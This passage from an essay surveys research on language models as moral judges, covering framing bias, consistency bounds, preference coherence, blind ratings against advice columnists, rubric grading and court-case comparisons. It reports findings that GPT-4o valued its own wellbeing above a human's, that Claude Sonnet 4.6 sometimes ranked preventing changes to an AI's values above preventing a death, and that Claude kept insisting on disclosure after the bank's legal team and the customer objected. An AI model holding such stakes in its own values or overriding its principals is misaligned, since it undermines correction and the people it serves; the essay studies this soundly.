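| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
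| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

A careful person might imagine the reversed situation to catch this inconsistency, but doing so made the models much worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative answer goes on to rationalize it. The two helpful prompts made the models think about the substance of the case before giving any answer.

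Even those prompts partly replaced one bias with another. Step-by-step thinking cut Gemma 3 27B's omission bias rate from 30% to 4%, but it raised the share of pairs in which the model said yes to both questions from 5% to 23%, and consistency improved by only seven points. Asking for a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias rate from 49% to 90%, while it lowered the average for the other seven models from 27% to 11%.

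Huang's results suggest that reasoning can reduce bias in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap shrank by 70 points when it reasoned first, and every bias that Huang measured in Claude Opus 5 was small at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's lean towards affirmative verdicts fell by about half. However, newer models were not reliably less biased than older ones, and models don't always reason when asked to. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of trials on its low reasoning setting.

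A low bias score can also mislead, because wording has most influence on a model that is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with an S-shaped curve. Let θ be how strongly the model favors an option, from −1 to 1, judging by its ratings. Let m be how far the wording shifts it, and let s be how gradually the model moves from rejecting options to endorsing them as θ rises. The probability that it endorses the option is then

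1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

with a plus sign for one wording and a minus sign for the other. Suppose that m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. An undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the option 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. If it strongly favors the option (θ = 0.8), the figures are over 99% and 92%. The wording pushes equally hard in both cases, but the gap falls from 64 points to 7.

A model will look unbiased if the test has few questions on which it is undecided. The low score for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning seems accurate, since the model was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and the wording still barely changed its answers. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switches so abruptly between rejecting and endorsing that its low scores are weak evidence of how susceptible it is.

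Most of the models in these experiments were small or old by late 2026. Huang tested the most recent ones, and even those are less capable than the strongest models now available. The large biases in Llama 2 7B or Gemma 3 12B are therefore poor evidence about the best current systems. But the results varied too much between models, and between settings of the same model, to assume that those systems have no such biases.

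### Whether a less biased model is a better judge

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that even if future models lost all of these biases, their decisions would not automatically improve. They cite a 2023 study in which more recent models showed fewer cognitive biases, and question whether developers should aim to reduce them.

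One reason Dentella and colleagues give is that biases can be useful. They point out that a doctor might deliberately mention a treatment's 90% survival rate, rather than its 10% mortality rate, to give a patient hope. This seems right about the doctor, but it doesn't show that the patient would be wise to accept the treatment under one description and refuse it under the other. It is also hard to think of anyone who benefits when a chatbot's advice about a roommate depends on whether the question says "leave" or "stay".

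Their other, stronger reason is that removing a bias means replacing it with something, and no replacement is morally neutral. A self-driving car with a bias towards inaction will drive straight into three pedestrians rather than swerve and hit one. If its designers remove the bias, they still have to decide which it should do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their test counts neither action nor inaction as morally better, so a model that always lets the deer suffer scores as well as one that always has it killed.

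Dentella and colleagues conclude that developers could either try to remove all cognitive biases or keep the ones that work well in the real world. The second policy requires somebody to make a moral judgment about which outcomes count as working well.

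## Consistency tests and what they can prove

Researchers can check a judge's moral verdicts against each other even without knowing the right answers. Contradictions set a minimum for how often the judge is wrong, but a judge that never contradicts itself may be repeating the same mistake.

### From contradiction to error

Suppose a judge answers pairs of yes-or-no questions, where the two questions in each pair are morally equivalent and have the same right outcome. When its two verdicts are incompatible, one of them must be wrong. If this happens in a fraction f of the pairs, the judge's error rate is at least f/2, because each pair contains two verdicts.

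Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which the second question reverses what happens if you do nothing. Gemma 3 12B gave incompatible verdicts in 56.0% of pairs. At least one verdict in each incompatible pair must be wrong, so at least 28% of its verdicts were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B gave incompatible verdicts in 15.6% of pairs, so at least about 8% of its verdicts were wrong. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, human participants switched sides on 14% of dilemmas within about a week, so at least 7% of their verdicts were wrong.

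A judge can also be wrong about both questions in a compatible pair. If w is the share of pairs in which this happens, the error rate is exactly f/2 + w. Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − f, the error rate can be anything from f/2 to 1 − f/2.

| Judge | Incompatible pairs | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 28% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 9% | 91% |
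| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 8% | 92% |
| A perfectly consistent judge | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As a judge becomes more consistent, the range of scores it could get widens at both ends. The test doesn't rule out that Gemma's verdicts were more accurate than Llama's, although that would be surprising.

These figures hold only for the test's cases, which Lee and colleagues chose to expose the bias. They also told the models not to abstain or hedge, so "too close to call" wasn't an available answer. If both outcomes are permissible, neither verdict is wrong and the bound doesn't apply.

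### Whether the two cases are really alike

A more fundamental objection is that acts and omissions may differ morally, since many people think killing is worse than letting die. If they are right, the two questions about the injured deer are not equivalent, and answering no to both doesn't show a mistake.

This objection can change which model looks worse. If we accept every double "no" as a reasonable reluctance to interfere, we count only the pairs in which the model said yes to both. Gemma 3 12B did that in 0.9% of pairs, so its guaranteed error falls from 28% to about half a percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 22.7% of pairs, so its guaranteed error is still about 11%. Gemma now looks much better than Gemini instead of much worse, because of a moral assumption that the test can't check.

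Rewording a question without changing what anyone does avoids this problem. Cheung and colleagues found gaps between responses to two wordings of everyday dilemmas. If we again assume that each dilemma has a right answer, half of each gap is a minimum error rate. That rate is about 2% for people and between 5% and 17% for the models.

Wording can also make models seem to hold different moral theories. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl suggested in 2025 that models give more utilitarian answers when they reason. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) points out that the 2025 prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", always offered "Yes" before "No", and named the trolley problem without describing it. When those features were changed, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to the lever case 99–100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

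### Coherent preferences that few people would endorse

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested consistency on a larger scale. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked how well a single ranking could explain each model's choices. In their statistical model, every outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², which allows for wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is

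Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For example, if x is worth one point more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

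Some of these coherent preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They inferred these exchange rates from curves fitted to many choices, and the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly. A ranking of human lives by nationality can be free of cycles, so passing a consistency test does not show that a model's preferences are moral.

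Larger models' preferences also resembled each other more closely. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data, so the models' agreement may only reflect a shared bias.

Later experiments confirmed that the preferences are coherent but cast doubt on how much they mean. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make similar choices among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts, and the exchange rate between money and human life typically varied by a factor of 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6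 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

The number of lives a sum of money is worth shouldn't depend on whether you are writing for Reddit or for a teacher. A model could therefore have no cycles within any context and still contradict itself between contexts. The model may also have been guessing what a typical Reddit user or schoolchild would write, a possibility Trhlik and colleagues leave open.

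Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for one it ranked low only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, when the researchers told the models to try hard, the resulting texts won 77% of the time.

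This eases the worry that GPT-4o secretly works to benefit Japan. It matters less for judging moral advice, since a person can also give sincere verdicts that don't motivate her. If a hospital asked a model to rank patients, a prejudice in the ranking would do harm whether or not the model tried harder to help the patients it ranked higher.

### Coherence as a method

Many philosophers rely on coherence even though it doesn't guarantee accuracy. They adjust their principles and verdicts to fit each other, a method that John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) named reflective equilibrium. They leave out verdicts they formed while angry, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. In the wide version, they also compare the result with rival moral theories and with what they know about psychology and society.

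As in the example of the boss who fired Tom, the result depends on how confident you were in each belief at the start. Critics of the method ask where that confidence comes from, since prejudices can also feel certain.

GPT-4o's preferences about nationality fall well short of reflective equilibrium. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether its choices were consistent with each other, but reflective equilibrium also requires them to fit its stated principles. If a model's stated principle is that all lives count equally, but it ranks them by country, counting cycles in its preferences won't reveal the contradiction. A test that also compared choices with stated principles would have revealed that prejudice, but it would find no inconsistency in Street's coherent Caligula, whose principles and verdicts agree perfectly.

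### Which differences matter

Anyone who builds a consistency test has to decide which differences between cases are irrelevant. Moral particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, deny that anyone can list these differences in advance. They think a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another. Someone's enjoyment of an act is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse. If particularists are right, showing that the default made no difference in a case about a deer doesn't show that it makes none in a case about a patient on a ventilator.

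Particularism doesn't undermine every consistency test. Nearly all philosophers, including particularists, agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. So if a judge gives different answers to exactly the same question, they would agree that something is wrong. Different answers are almost as strong evidence of a mistake when only the punctuation or the order of the options changes. The evidence is a little weaker when a character's name changes, because names suggest sex and ethnicity, and much weaker when the default is reversed. The more a test changes, the more its conclusion depends on its designer's moral judgment.

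A good judge must also change her verdict when the facts call for it. A model that always answered "never break the rule" would pass any test of consistent rule-following, even if it rejected a small lie that would save a life. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studied changes that psychologists have found to influence people. It used 302 dilemmas from the collection that Lee and colleagues drew on. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

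Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. On average, the models responded most to explicit benefits. A sample of 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas and responded most to relationships (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8). Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift in the same cases as people.

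Whether these shifts were improvements depends on the variation. Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the physical consequences the same throughout. If they succeeded, adding "terrified screams" only spells out what readers should already have assumed about a kidnapping, and a changed verdict is a framing effect. If readers took the screams to mean that the hostages were suffering more than they had thought, changing the verdict was reasonable. Replacing strangers with your family changes the case, but philosophers disagree about whether it should change the verdict. An impartial utilitarian would say it shouldn't, while people who believe in special duties to family would say it should.

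Matching people's shifts is therefore a poor definition of success. Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to raise or lower a model's sensitivity by altering its internal activity, and suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity than a personal assistant. Developers who use this method will have to decide which considerations should change a verdict.

### When a judge should be undecided

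People facing hard choices often decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on cases in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The team presented the results at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, in June 2026, though most of the models dated from 2024 or early 2025.

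In the first set of 14 cases, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6%. When the researchers added an option to flip a coin, people used it in most kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The first of these results doesn't show that the models were less undecided than people. If 83 people choose one patient and 17 choose the other, each of them may be certain of their choice. A model that always sides with the majority could be choosing as a fair vote would. The coin-flip option is better evidence because it let each participant say that the choice was too close.

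A coin flip is a good answer when two patients have equally strong claims, because it gives them equal chances. A model that always settles such cases by some trivial difference gives one kind of patient no chance. Asking for more information is right when the information exists and can be obtained while the kidney is still usable. Uncertainty about which claim is stronger is a weaker reason to flip a coin. A judge who is rightly 70% sure that one patient has the stronger claim will choose correctly 70% of the time by following her view and 50% of the time by flipping. People may also flip for a worse reason. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State's report on the study (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says that people perhaps express indecision because they don't want to "accept agency".

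So the models' decisiveness was a fault only when the claims really were balanced or important facts were missing, and the study had no independent way to identify those cases. But Dickerson and colleagues give a reason to distrust some of the models' confidence. In another set of comparisons, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking habits. People usually favored the younger patient too, but some gave the kidney to an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

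The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may have occurred because people differed from each other in ways the models had no information about. Two simple statistical models trained on the same decisions correctly predicted only 64% and 67% of them.

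### Coherence before content

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, an argument from September 2026, holds that developers should worry about consistency before they choose which values to give a model. Whatever values they choose, a model can't reliably follow them if its verdicts depend on irrelevant wording. The researchers propose four conditions that don't require agreement about which verdicts are right:

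- Rewording a case shouldn't change the verdict.
- As the stakes rise, the verdict may change, but it shouldn't swing back and forth.
- The model shouldn't choose one way half the time and the other way half the time in the same case.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model should take that option.

One study tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one job, a model monitoring a chemical plant had to decide whether to stop a leak without legal approval. Each case came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and each model faced every combination 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording a case changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the change was as large as 99 points. Doing well in one job didn't mean doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored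 0.99 out of 1 at the chemical plant and 0.21 when answering a bank customer's questions about privacy.

The researchers designed the cases to make both options defensible, so the f/2 bound doesn't apply. The instability is still a serious problem. Two customers with the same needs could get opposite treatment because somebody phrased their notes differently, and that would be unfair even if each decision were acceptable by itself.

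The third condition need not conflict with the case for flipping coins. A model that recommends a coin flip whenever two patients are equally deserving gives the same verdict every time, and everyone can see that chance will decide. If a model instead confidently names one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday, chance is still deciding, but the people who rely on the model can't see that.

It is harder to accept that coherence can be measured without any moral content. Deciding that a new wording preserves everything relevant, or that a larger leak is a more serious version of the same case, is already a moral judgment. For paraphrases that judgment is nearly trivial, so the 99-point result is convincing. The fourth condition requires a more substantial moral judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that it is a moral commitment.

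Models with opposite policies can also both score highly. When the bank's customer asked about privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 mostly followed the bank's instruction to send a link instead. They scored 0.81 and 0.80. The researchers intended this, since they were testing for a minimum requirement. They also admit that training models to score well might encourage rigid rule-following. Claude kept insisting on disclosure even after the legal team said the documents contained errors and the customer said she would rather read the policy online.

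## Blind ratings and expert rubrics comparing models with people

A consistency test can't show which of two consistent judges is better, so many researchers have asked people whether they prefer moral advice from models or from humans, usually without telling them which is which.

### Chatbots against advice columnists

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten advice columns. They showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

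In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that the raters thought GPT-4 reasoned better than undergraduate philosophy students. The raters could also tell the two apart, perhaps because nobody had told GPT-4 to write like a person. Undergraduates set a fairly low standard for comparison, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

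In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Raters considered GPT-4o's advice more trustworthy and more correct than his. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's answers.

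Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 of his columns published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. Members of the public preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, ethics experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%, but only the public's preference was statistically significant. There were only 11 experts, all academics or clergy, and their true rate of preferring GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. When other participants rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same.

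### Guessing the author

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri studied how people's agreement with an answer relates to who they think wrote it in *A moral Turing test* (2026). Qian works at Google DeepMind and the other two at European universities. Although the paper came out in August 2026, the researchers tested two versions of GPT-3.5, and they describe their results as a snapshot of that generation.

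Thirty people and the two models answered 60 questions, some of them moral dilemmas, with a yes or no and a reason. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess, and were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. Shortening the older model's answers and adding typos made them harder to detect, though people still did better than chance.

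People agreed with the AI answers more than with the human ones in dilemmas that require harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI.

Garcia and colleagues interpret the second result as prejudice against AI. But the raters formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so disliking an answer may also have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it. Raters tended to disagree with answers containing words like "lives" and "save", and in the set with added typos they also took such words as a sign of AI.

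Meincke and colleagues have better evidence of prejudice because they randomly assigned who saw the author's name. In their experiment with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% of the time with them. A third group, who had to choose before seeing any advice, picked the AI only 27.4% of the time. But the researchers asked this group whose advice they would rather receive, and asked the others which advice was more useful. That difference may partly explain why the third group picked the AI less often than the group that saw labels.

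Raters may have preferred the AI answers in footbridge-type dilemmas simply because they agreed with the verdicts. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement by averaging whether raters accepted the verdict and whether they accepted the reason. The preference was statistically significant only for the newer model, which rejected sacrificing people in these dilemmas more often than the human writers did. Raters often rejected such sacrifices too.

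### What a high rating shows

A rating measures how persuasive the rater finds an answer. If good reasons persuaded her, a high rating is evidence that the answer is good, but she may also have given it because she liked the writing or already agreed with the verdict.

Suppose a woman asks whether she must tell her brother about their father's second will, and 60% of raters wrongly think she doesn't have to. If all raters prefer the advice they already agree with, the wrong advice will win 60% of the comparisons, which is about how often GPT-4 beat Appiah among members of the public.

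Appiah's own explanation is similar. In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026), Terwiesch says that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", and Terwiesch agrees. A typical rater should prefer a model that expresses the average opinion well to a philosopher with an unusual opinion, even when the philosopher is right.

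In one experiment with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* found that participants accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. If reasons make so little difference to whether people accept advice, the popularity of a piece of advice is weak evidence that the reasons given for it are good.

Raters also seem to prefer advice that tells them clearly what to do. In four of the 20 newspaper dilemmas, people who had read both pieces of advice chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These dilemmas were less emotional than most (one was about moving unattended beach gear), and Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Clear instructions are useful in an advice column, but they can still be wrong.

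Ratings can rule out some failures. People gave GPT-4's advice about 5 out of 7 on average, which they presumably wouldn't have done if it had often been cruel or absurd, as Delphi's answers sometimes were. But ratings reveal little about errors that most raters would miss, and a judge more reliable than humans would have to avoid many of those.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

Researchers can learn more from raters by asking them about particular skills instead of overall quality. Kilov and colleagues asked models and people five questions about each scenario: which features mattered morally, how much each mattered (with weights adding up to 100), why it mattered, what overall judgment followed, and what further information would help. Raters then compared pairs of answers on each skill.

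The first experiment used 12 scenarios from four published collections. GPT-4o did significantly better than lay people on four of the five skills, and every model did so on at least one. But published scenarios make moral judgment easier because they leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and use words like "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious. Someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice without such help that the injury matters and that details like the day of the week don't.

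For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language and hide the important features among irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher picked the best 12. The results can be converted into the chance that a model's answer would beat the lay answer at identifying the important features.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
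|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching an overall judgment, and Gemini was better than lay people at spotting missing information. The models' weakness was therefore mostly in deciding what mattered, which fits the bias experiments where irrelevant stories changed models' verdicts.

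The irrelevant detail may not explain the whole reversal. Models could have memorized the published scenarios but not the new ones. The two experiments also used different lay writers, and the raters were mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second. Because the scores are relative to the lay answers, better lay writers would make every model look worse.

The comparison with philosophers, who did no better than lay people, has a similar problem. Kilov and colleagues picked the best answer for each scenario from about five lay answers but only three philosophers' answers, which gave the lay side a slight advantage. The raters also did not agree strongly. In a typical comparison, about 73% chose the same answer, but if eight raters chose at random, the larger group would average about 64%.

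### Grading against an expert's checklist

*MoReBench* uses rubrics instead of raters' preferences. Each rubric lists points that a good analysis should include or avoid. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote at least 20 points for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each point has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An AI grader decides whether an answer contains each point.

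In principle, an answer earns a point's weight by including a good point or avoiding a bad one, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns. Suppose a rubric has two good points, weighted 3 and 2, and one bad point, weighted −3. An answer that includes the first good point, omits the second and avoids the bad one earns 3 + 3 out of 8, or 75%.

On average, the visible reasoning of the 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the points about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of the points about logical process, which concern how a response weighs conflicting considerations. The AI grader often disagreed with the human experts who graded a sample of the same responses, so some of these grades are wrong.

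The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favored particular conclusions. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality analyses of the same 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. The rubrics are therefore fair to both sides, but they can't measure how reliably a judge reaches the right answer, because if a dilemma has only one, an expert who argues for the wrong answer can score just as well.

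### Whether the checklists underrate models

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a June 2026 paper by Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar (a co-author of the Kilov study), argues that this method makes models look worse than they are. An ordinary answer can't mention every relevant consideration, and leaving one out doesn't show that the model is unaware of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, they used MoReBench's AI grader to check how much of the expert's rubric the model's rubric covered.

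| Model | Share of the expert's rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models can clearly identify most of the considerations that their ordinary answers leave out. But the four small models, with about three to eight billion parameters, do almost as well. Llama 3.1 8B identified more of these considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it gave contradictory answers on more than half of the pairs in Lee and colleagues' test of omission bias.

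Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge and are just worse at organizing it into an answer. They may be right, but the measure may also be too lenient to distinguish good moral judges from bad ones. A long list of sensible headings, such as the people affected and the long-term consequences, will cover much of what an expert says about almost any dilemma. Scoring lists written for one dilemma against an expert's rubric for another would help test this explanation. Length may also matter, since GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 points per dilemma and the experts about 23.

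A stricter comparison gives a much lower figure. Zhu and Lazar compared the wording of the rubrics by computer for 500 dilemmas and found that only 53.5% of the experts' points had a close match among the points made by 11 models. They note that this probably understates the overlap, because two differently worded points can express the same concern. The true figure may lie between the two figures.

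Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' points are too narrow. Under MoReBench's instructions, each point should be something most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the experts' points as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and another model reviewed the changes. In a dilemma about refusing medication, the expert wanted the answer to mention that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. Under the rewritten point, the answer only has to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating.

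The rewriting raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%. GPT-5.4 rose from 70% to 90%, and Gemma 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, rose from 70% to 89%. The experts did break their own rule, so the original scores were probably too low. But if a very small model and a leading one both get about 90% on an exam, it can't show that either is an excellent moral judge. The narrow points may also have contained the experts' insight.

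The points that only one side raised also suggest this. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting steps to take, compared with 21% of the experts' extra points. Only 15% of the models' extra points concerned consequences, harms and benefits, compared with 36% of the experts'.

In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The expert noted that the other band members may be blameless, and that another journalist would probably write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's answer included a suggestion to consult an editor, which would be good advice in nearly any newsroom dilemma. But it also raised the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible conflict of interest, which the expert had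 missed.

Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' ordinary answers are above or below human level. MoReBench offers a partial comparison, in the experts' analyses that scored 0.53 and 0.55, but it is unclear what those scores mean. The models in Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis earned between 63% and 75% of the available weight before the rewriting. If the experts' scores follow the published formula, which runs from −1 to 1, the experts earned about 77%, slightly more than any of the models. If the scores are simple shares, the experts earned about 54%, well below all of the models.

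### Imitated reasoning

A good list of considerations is poor evidence of good judgment if a small model can list nearly everything an expert would mention and still judge badly. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas, Joshua May and their co-authors call this kind of difficulty the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data even though the considerations it mentions don't affect its verdict. On a familiar case, its answer can be word for word the same as one reached by actual moral reasoning.

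Haas and her co-authors would test for imitation with the kind of varied cases that May described, chosen so that they are unlikely to be in the training data. For example, the five people on the main track of a trolley problem might already be dead. A model that still recommends killing one person to save them has followed the familiar story and overlooked the fact that they can't be saved. If half of the changes in such a test should reverse the verdict, a model that always repeats the familiar answer will get that half wrong, and a model that changes its answer whenever the story looks unusual will get the other half wrong.

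These tests work best where nearly everyone agrees which changes matter. They can therefore catch an incompetent judge, but they are less informative about the disputed questions where a better-than-human judge would be most useful. People should take the same tests, since they can also imitate moral reasoning without doing it. The philosophers who endorsed different principles depending on which trolley story they had read first could presumably have defended either one fluently.

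Another way to detect imitation is to compare a model's reasons with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, from March 2026, reports that models of all sizes use high-minded moral language and that some choose actions that conflict with the reasons they give. This fits the small models' success at writing rubrics. If a model explains at length why honesty matters and then recommends a lie, a grader who counts considerations will still give it most of the marks. MoReBench's points about logical process might catch some of these contradictions, but Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics can't yet properly test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

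## Experiments that give models and judges the same court case

In court cases, unlike newspaper dilemmas, statutes and earlier decisions often settle what a judge ought to decide, whether or not anyone likes the outcome. Researchers can also give a model and a judge the same case file, but they seldom get the chance because judges are hard to recruit. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), judges tend to take offense at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent or subjective. The best-known comparisons reuse two experiments on US federal judges that Harvard law professor Holger Spamann and his colleagues ran before ChatGPT existed.

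### A war-crimes appeal

For *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked 32 judges to decide a fictitious appeal modeled on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was massacring civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the massacres. The judges only had to decide whether aiding and abetting requires such "specific direction". If it does, the general goes free; otherwise, his conviction stands.

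The researchers varied two things. Some judges read about Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Vuković, a Serb who had said in court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The judges also received one of two precedents, which either required specific direction or rejected it. The researchers' *Online Appendix* lists every verdict, which gives these totals:

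| Defendant | Outcome the precedent favored | Judges | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | Acquittal | 6 | 3 |
| Horvat | Conviction | 11 | 4 |
| Vuković | Acquittal | 8 | 6 |
| Vuković | Conviction | 7 | 7 |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 87% of the time and Horvat's 41%, although the two men had given the same kind of help with the same knowledge. The precedent made almost no difference. Judges upheld the conviction 64% of the time when it favored acquittal and 61% when it favored conviction. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Three judges gave written reasons that contradict their recorded verdicts, so they may have entered the wrong verdict. Correcting those verdicts reduces the gap between the defendants from 45 points to 40.

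In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same case that, by their count, 31 judges had decided. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

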